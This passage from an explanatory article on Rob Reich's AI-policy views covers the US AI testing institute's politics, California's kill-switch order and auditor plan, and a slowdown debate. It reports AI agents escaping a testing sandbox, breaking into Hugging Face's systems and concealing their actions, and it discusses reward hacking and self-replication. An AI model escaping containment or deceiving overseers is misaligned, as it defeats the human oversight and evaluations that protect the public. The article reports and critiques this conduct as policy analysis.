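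Reich's point about liability applies to both good and bad test results. A clean result might help a company in court, but having ignored a warning would hurt it badly. That risk could make the company more careful, or it could lead the company to hand over its next model too late for a thorough test. Under a voluntary agreement, the government can do little about a late handover except object.

Reich worried more that people would mistake the institute for a safety certification agency. Its tests covered a few specific dangers and did not show whether a chatbot was reliable for most everyday uses, such as giving medical advice. He said the staff were "always at pains" to make this clear, and the o1 report warns against taking its results as a sign that any system is "safe or appropriate for release". Some readers instead drew overly negative conclusions from the tests. *Bio Risks and Broken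 Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, presents the findings on a single Claude model as raising "alarming questions about the state of AI safety".

This worry conflicts with Reich's account of why companies cooperate. Companies benefit from outside testing because it reassures people, but it does so only if people treat a completed test as some evidence of safety. If everyone took the disclaimer literally, the line about homework and the legal protection would both be worth much less. Reich doesn't say how to keep the incentive without the false assurance. Publishing the full results partly solves the problem, because readers can then see how narrow the tests were.

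### Should the network include China?

A listener asked Reich whether Western institutes should seek early access to Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. He answered by describing a design problem the institute had faced in creating the international network, and stressed that the views were his own.

One option was to build the network on democracy and human rights, which would make it a group of like-minded allies and keep China out. The case for this is partly practical, because governments that already trust one another can share sensitive findings, such as a test that reveals how to get dangerous help from a model. Another option was to build it on the science of AI safety and the norms of open science. Every country has an interest in preventing an engineered epidemic, so any government willing to share its best tests could join, including China's. Reich's third option was "deliberate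 strategic ambiguity", which would leave the principle unstated and put off the decision. He thought there were good arguments on both sides and did not choose outright.

The network ended up closest to the third option. Its members call themselves "technical organisations" in their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), and the San Francisco program was open to scientists from governments outside the network. But China was not a member. The network was not strictly a club of liberal democracies either, since it included Singapore, where one party has governed since independence.

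Open science has limits even among allies. The British institute withheld its biology findings on o1, although it had tested the model alongside the Americans. Such findings can be dangerous to publish, and test questions lose their value once developers train models on them. These limits suggest a narrower form of cooperation than either of Reich's first two options. Governments that distrust each other could still compare methods, such as how many attempts to allow a model or how to report uncertainty, while keeping their most dangerous questions secret. The joint trial on Llama was of this kind. It used harmless subjects and a model anyone could download, so Chinese scientists could have taken part at little risk.

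Reich seems to favor the scientific option. He didn't want the network to become a tool of geopolitics, and he supported "track two" dialogues, unofficial meetings where experts from rival countries can talk without representing their governments. American policy has since gone the other way. The institute's successor has a mandate to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems and to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. In 2026 it published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

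### Can a public body of experts stay out of politics?

Reich's answer about China reflects his more general view that democracies need some public institutions that are devoted to science and partly insulated from partisan politics. His example is the Federal Reserve, which answers to elected politicians in important ways but tries to manage the economy on the basis of expertise. He wanted the institute, too, to be unambiguously public without being an instrument of whichever party held power. He accepted that full insulation from politics is impossible.

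Critics of this idea can reply that such a body is political from the start, because somebody has to decide its purpose. In an opinion piece on the institute's later renaming, Carvao (2025) argues that language about governing AI is "never neutral" and that the new name marked a shift from public accountability and long-term risk toward speed and competition.

The choice of tests raises the same difficulty. In his 2024 interview, Reich said better standards should answer, among other questions, whether a model would amplify bias and discrimination. The o1 evaluation covered hacking, biology and software development. There may have been good reasons to leave out discrimination, but doing so is a judgment about which harms matter most, and *System Error* argues that technical experts shouldn't make such judgments on everyone's behalf.

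The best defense of Reich's position is a division of work in which elected officials would decide which dangers to look for, and experts would measure them and publish the results whether or not the government liked them. This arrangement is reasonable, but it needs legal protection. The Federal Reserve has a founding statute, its own income and governors with 14-year terms. The institute had none of these, and its director could lose the job at any time.

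Even supporters of the testing body have asked it to do incompatible things. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, calls for Congress both to let the body carry out the administration's AI priorities and to protect its mission from political turnover. But an agency that carries out one president's priorities can expect the next president to change them.

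### From AISI to CAISSI

In March 2025 Reich had his "fingers crossed" that the institute's work would continue in something close to its existing form. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left, but most of the staff remained. He reasoned that biological weapons and cyberattacks should worry a Trump administration as much as a Biden one. He feared that the government's mass dismissals of recently hired employees would unintentionally gut the institute.

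On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST and became the industry's main point of contact in government. Lutnick, quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". But in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, MacKenzie saw the core mission continuing under a new name. Reich had hoped for the same, and for about a year this reading held up fairly well, as the center kept testing models with its British counterpart and more companies signed up.

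In April 2026 the administration fired a new director of the center within days of hiring him. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The center later took its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which adopts the president's preferred term for AI.

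In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that moved some of the power over testing to the director of the NSA. It created a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities, for which the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Participating companies give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the director's dual role because no outsider can catch a mistake.

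The White House completed the detailed framework on August 3 but had still not published it in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that this nominally voluntary system was de facto licensing. Conner also asked whether it bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, joint tests with Britain like those of 2024 could become impossible.

Political supervision of the center has tightened too. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it, and in October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior staff to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

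ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had stopped publishing its research by November. Members of Congress had been asking why since August. Critics feared that officials would soften findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center influence and money. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has sponsored a bill to establish the center in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million.

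Reich was right that concern about weapons and hacking would keep the testing going under a president who dislikes regulation. NIST's account of the center's mandate still includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. He had also hoped that the institute would keep roughly its old form, but it did not. The mass dismissals he feared did less damage than decisions about who would run the center and whether the public would see its results. His own job also seems to have disappeared, since the mandate provides for work with companies, evaluators, federal agencies and foreign governments but doesn't mention civil society.

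## Reich's views on AI risk and independent oversight

When Reich joined the AI Safety Institute in 2024, he based his warning about AI on the example of social media, whose harms had spread well before governments did much about them. By September 2026 he was more worried about AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) deceiving the people in charge of them. That July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

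Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* describes a panel on which Reich discussed the incident with the computer scientist Diyi Yang and the physicist Surya Ganguli. Yang said researchers already knew about reward hacking, in which a model satisfies its stated objective through a shortcut. She was struck by the scale, with hundreds of agents working together over an extended period. Ganguli argued that groups of interacting models can develop behavior that a single chatbot doesn't show, and that the science of such groups has barely begun.

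Reich said he was less worried by the coordination than by the apparent deliberate deception described in the forensic reports by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations. Researchers do not yet have a mature science of why frontier models behave as they do, and he concluded that "we have genuine cause for concern."

An agent that hides its actions creates a problem for regulators whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. A safety evaluation is informative only if a model behaves much the same when nobody is testing it, and hidden actions undermine that assumption. Reich worries most about this behavior, and it weakens better testing, the remedy he most favors.

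Both of his worries go back to *System Error*. Reward hacking, like Facebook's use of its user count, involves a poor proxy. But Facebook's managers could see what their metric rewarded and could have changed it, while developers of AI agents struggle to predict or explain what groups of agents will do. Reich told Pinney in October that really dangerous possibilities were no longer hypothetical, and that protecting people's security is one of government's oldest purposes.

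### From "existential" to "catastrophic" risk

In his March 2025 talk, Reich described how AI safety advocates moved from the term "existential risk" to "catastrophic risk." An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future, while a catastrophic risk can be much smaller, such as an epidemic that kills a million people.

Around 2014 to 2016, Reich said, AI safety was mainly a concern of effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. They spoke of "X-risk" and of thought experiments such as an AI that wipes out humanity to make paperclips. National security officials who knew little about AI dismissed this, but they paid attention when they saw a demonstration of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon. Advocates therefore began to speak of catastrophic risk and built more demonstrations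 of security risks. "And it worked," Reich said. By early 2025 he saw the vocabulary changing again, to "transformational AI", which also covers effects on jobs.

Reich said he was describing what he thought had happened, not endorsing it. He couldn't name anyone who had carried out the strategy, and he only guessed at who had built the first biological demonstration. His account is plausible as the recollection of someone who knew many of the people involved, but it doesn't establish that they had a plan. Some of them may simply have come to think biological weapons were the nearer danger.

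The new label affected what governments looked for. Reich noted that an early focus on security tends to perpetuate itself, and the audience member who had raised the subject worried that this focus would serve users' privacy poorly. But the older concern remained. Reich's list of what the voluntary federal tests were for includes "autonomous replication", a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. The Hugging Face incident involved both concerns, since AI agents escaped their controls and then carried out a cyberattack of the kind security officials understand.

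### Effective altruism

Reich criticized effective altruism before he began working on AI. In 2015, responding in Boston Review to the philosopher Peter Singer's defense of the movement, Reich argued that effective altruists seem to want experts in maximizing the good to be in charge, which makes their politics a kind of technocracy and leaves little room for democracy. He later made the same complaint about engineers in *System Error*.

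He wrote this as something of an insider. He was then on the board of GiveWell, the charity evaluator, and was there when it created Open Philanthropy, which became a leading funder of AI safety. At the 2025 talk he asked whether his hosts, the research group FAR.AI, had money from Open Philanthropy, guessed that they did, and said this was a good bet anywhere in the field. *Just Giving* offers a reason this matters, since a single private funder can shape which dangers a young field studies.

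In the talk, Reich said he had "love and affection" for his effective altruist friends but called the movement politically unskilled. He accused it of communicating with hubris and said its members talk about intellectual humility more often than they practice it.

Defenders such as the philosopher Brian Berkey reply that effective altruism doesn't rule out politics. If changing a law would do more good than buying mosquito nets, an effective altruist should work on the law. This answers the charge that the movement neglects institutions, and Reich's story of advocates winning over security officials suggests that some effective altruists became quite good at politics. But it doesn't answer his deeper objection that the public should have a part in choosing what results to pursue, because someone can lobby a democracy skillfully while still regarding it as a means to a result already chosen.

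### Why law lags, and what to prepare

At a talk in 2025, a listener expected a great deal to happen within five years and thought the government was radically unprepared. Reich agreed, and said the same of society as a whole. He thought the White House understood the dangers fairly well and that the open question was how to manage the politics. But in the same talk he also defended democracy's lag behind new technology as "a feature, not a bug".

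He then said that policy can change in small steps, as he thought AI policy had so far, or after a catastrophe, when politicians have to be seen doing something. His examples of the second were the Patriot Act, which followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the response to the Tuskegee study. Reich doesn't think reform logically requires a disaster, but he sees a historical pattern: "it's perverse to wish for a catastrophe, but nevertheless, we await one."

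He therefore advised advocates to have complete regulatory plans ready for several kinds of catastrophe, so that a government in a hurry would have something good to adopt. He thought far fewer people were working on such plans than on small reforms.

The premise about lag holds best for harm that builds slowly. When a country requires seat belts late, people die during the delay, but the law still protects everyone who drives afterward. With an engineered virus, the first failure could be the worst, and a law passed afterward would come too late for most of the people it was meant to protect. Reich's advice about plans doesn't help in that case, because it takes effect only after the disaster.

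Reich's condition for regulation is also hard to apply to AI. He wanted regulators to wait until a technology had matured and spread, but he acknowledged in the same answer that AI had spread widely while its capabilities were still changing fast. A government that waits for AI to mature might wait indefinitely.

Reich's comparison with medicine suggests, though he doesn't say so, that a democracy can be slow to write its first rules and still check every later product in advance. Drug regulation arrived long after the drug trade, but a company now needs approval before it sells a new drug.

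*System Error* sounded much more worried about delay, and The Atlantic's headline for its excerpt described democracy as losing a race with disruption. The two positions are compatible if some delay is useful but too much is ruinous. But Reich offers no test for when a delay has become too long.

The Patriot Act also shows the danger of acting on ready-made plans. Congress passed it within seven weeks of the attacks, and it greatly expanded government surveillance. Frightened legislators have little time to find the faults in such a plan. If democratic choice matters as much as Reich says, the public needs to debate these plans before a disaster.

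### The California order and report

California has since come fairly close to Reich's second model of change, though after an alarm rather than a catastrophe. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a kill switch for shutting down a frontier model in an emergency. On September 18, 2026, amid alarm over rogue AI agents, he revived the idea in an executive order (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Legislators had already debated the plan he drew on, which partly answers the objection about haste.

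The order directed the Government Operations Agency to speed up the state's new oversight laws, according to MyNewsLA's *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). One of them, Senate Bill 813, sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, outside bodies that assess AI systems for safety. Another creates a state registry of AI auditors. The order also called for recommendations on a kill switch and on placing outside verifiers inside AI companies. Mills (2026), in *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*, connects the proposal for outside verifiers to a weakness in SB 53, California's existing frontier AI law, which relies on developers' own assurances.

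Newsom named his four advisers on September 23: Reich; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who designs legal and technical systems for governing AI; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter product leader who became the first White House chief digital officer. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), the embedded verifiers would check companies' safety frameworks and independently assess their safety evaluations. Reich was also advising the state on SB 53. Stanford HAI's *Response to US AI Safety Institute’s Request for Comment* lists a September 25 paper on carrying out that law, which he wrote with Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley.

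The state published the recommendations on November 18, two days after the deadline. News reports credited them to the panel, but the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) states that the Government Operations Agency developed the report in consultation with the four experts and the state's emergency office. Reich advised on the report and publicly praised it, but its proposals are not necessarily all his.

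The main change is from voluntary to compulsory oversight. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and outside parties would test models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to show that they can shut down their large systems. If a company refused to contain a dangerous model, officials could order an immediate shutdown.

According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters story, companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the current 15 days. They would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

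The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI praised the report for including a ban, but the governor's office describes a power to cap it, which officials might use lightly or not at all.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can propose bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. AVERI, an auditing nonprofit that supports the recommendations, urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using the powers he already has, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

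### Independent assessment

Reich's own public statements in California are about independent assessment, in which someone an AI company doesn't control checks its safety claims. When he joined the group, he said he wanted to speed up the science of testing and build "robust frameworks of independent assessment and oversight". When the report came out, he complained that the cafeteria that sells sandwiches to an AI company's staff gets more oversight than the models the company designs.

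The line is a little unfair to SB 53 and to the federal testers, but it is right about enforcement powers. A restaurant can't decline a health inspection, and an inspector who finds a serious hazard can close the kitchen, but the AI Safety Institute had no such powers.

Health inspectors usually work for the government, but California would rely heavily on private auditors. If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them.

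Under the report's proposals, the state would license auditors and could revoke the license of one that lacked independence or expertise. The state would also consider having officials assign auditors to companies. This is probably the stronger safeguard, because an auditor who expects the next job to come from the state has less to lose by delivering bad news. But officials would have to be able to tell a competent auditor from a weak one, and there is not yet much agreement on what a good audit consists of, which reflects Reich's earlier complaint that the AI profession is immature.

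Reich also argues that innovation depends on safety. In September he said the two "go hand in hand in any responsible marketplace" and that society will gain AI's benefits only if governance establishes trust. In 2024 he had treated this as an open question. The newer claim is too strong as a general rule, because AI has already spread through workplaces, health care and schools without such oversight. It is more convincing as a forecast of what happens after a serious accident. Some safety rules do slow innovation, including a cap on self-improving AI, which is meant to hold back a line of research.

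In arguing for state-level action, he uses the old American phrase "laboratories of democracy" for states that try out different policies. A state's failed experiment usually hurts mainly its own residents, but California is home to some of the world's largest AI companies, and a rule that changes how they train a model changes it for users everywhere. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) makes a related point, that California's choices in implementing SB 53 affect AI governance across the country and abroad. This reach makes the experiment more useful if it works and more harmful if it doesn't. People outside California can also fairly complain that they had no vote on it. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt the state's framework or treat it as a minimum.

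### Containment and the kill switch

Asked about the Hugging Face attack, Reich told Pinney that building a sandbox (a sealed testing environment) that no agent could escape would be a "band-aid". He thought it would be better to speed up work on measuring AI and give policymakers better tools for understanding it. The other HAI panelists also wanted more research, and the panel's proposals included designing systems for safety from the start.

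Reich is right that containment doesn't address why an agent tries to escape, and that agents with jobs to do in the world can't stay contained. But the contrast between containment and measurement is too sharp. The agents escaped from a testing environment, so in this case the measurement itself went wrong because containment was inadequate. Finding out what a dangerous model can do requires a safe place to test it.

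Reich's band-aid remark was about sandboxes and should not be read as his view of kill switches. A kill switch serves a different purpose because it acts after containment has failed.

Supporters want a way to shut a model down to be in place before it is needed. In Congress, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require frontier companies to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down an advanced model when catastrophe threatens, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Lieu's office. California's report goes further in one respect, because it would also let the state order companies to do so.

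The technical objection is that no such switch exists. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that a powerful system runs across many computers, so it can't be shut down from a single point. Companies are instead building layers of defense that detect suspicious behavior, stop AI agents and cut off their computing resources. A law could still require those layers and make companies practice using them. But the layers all depend on noticing trouble early, which is harder when an agent conceals its actions. They also work only on machines the company can reach, so they can't stop a model that outsiders have downloaded.

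The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* makes the more radical objection that a mandated switch would cause the disaster it is supposed to prevent. This could happen, because a switch for a widely used AI system would be an attractive target for hackers, and as hospitals and power companies come to rely on such systems, a sudden shutdown could endanger people. These risks are good reasons to restrict who can order a shutdown and to plan for its effects, but they are weaker reasons to have no means of shutdown at all, since companies would then have to improvise one during an attack.

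*California will need more than a 'kill switch'* (2026), a guest commentary in CalMatters, took the middle position that a switch isn't enough by itself. The November report is consistent with that view, since it puts the shutdown power alongside standards, outside testing and faster reporting.

### Jacob Coxon's case for a slowdown

All these measures would let AI development continue under supervision. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, thinks development has to slow down. He made the case in a conversation with Reich at Stanford on November 9, before an audience of about 200. Grayson (2026) reported the conversation for the Stanford Daily in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*.

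Coxon would cap the training of new models at 5 percent of AI computing power. An international agency, perhaps resembling the European physics laboratory CERN, would enforce the cap by monitoring how chips are used. He wants researchers to use the extra time to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human values, and companies to release models in small steps. He argued that financial incentives push companies to go as fast as possible, and that companies talk about slowing down mainly to keep worried employees from leaving.

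If Coxon is right about the incentives, outside assessment has a gap, because an auditor can find that each model passes its tests while the whole industry moves too fast for anyone to know which tests to run. He also argued that attack is easier than defense in biological warfare, so someone with a weaker model could still harm someone with a stronger one. A lag in the law is most dangerous for this kind of harm.

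Coxon's plan also has a large gap because it depends on governments agreeing to inspect one another's chips. The HAI discussion treated US-China competition as a major reason even a simple pause is hard to imagine. California can't negotiate an international inspection agreement, though it can license auditors. Its proposed cap on self-improving AI is the measure closest to what Coxon proposes, but the cap would bind only companies under California's jurisdiction.

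Reich's role in the conversation was to ask questions, including whether the world was on the brink of an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, runaway growth in AI's abilities. When Coxon called having to resort to political activism "kind of cringe", Reich asked whether he would prefer a benevolent technocrat to solve all the problems. "Yeah, ideally," Coxon said. "But it looks like we have to do it." It is unclear from Reich's questions whether he supports a slowdown.

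Mehran Sahami, Reich's co-author on *System Error*, asked from the audience whether companies could measure the mass unemployment a model might cause before releasing it. Coxon said such effects are hard to measure in advance, so he wanted releases to come in small steps.
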